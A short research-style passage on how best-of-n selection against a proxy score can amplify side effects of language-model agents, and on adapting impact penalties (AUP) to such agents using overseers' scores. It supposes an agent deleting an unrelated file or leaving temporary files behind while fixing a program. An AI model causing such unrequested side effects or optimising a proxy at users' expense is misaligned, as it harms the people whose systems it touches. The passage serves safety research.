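A language model's usual behavior gives some protection against side effects. Suppose a model asked to fix a program deletes an unrelated file in one attempt out of 1,000. Using a proxy score to choose the best of ten complete attempts raises this rate at most tenfold, to one in 100, even if the proxy ignores the file. But if the model leaves temporary files behind in half its attempts, the tenfold limit provides no protection, and best-of-10 might leave them almost every time.

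An impact penalty could penalize such habits because it compares an action with a cautious alternative rather than with the model's usual behavior. Computing the original AUP penalty would require learning a Q-function for each auxiliary goal, which is rarely practical for an agent that writes code or uses a computer. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents by measuring how much a group of overseers' scores for an action differ from their scores for a cautious default.
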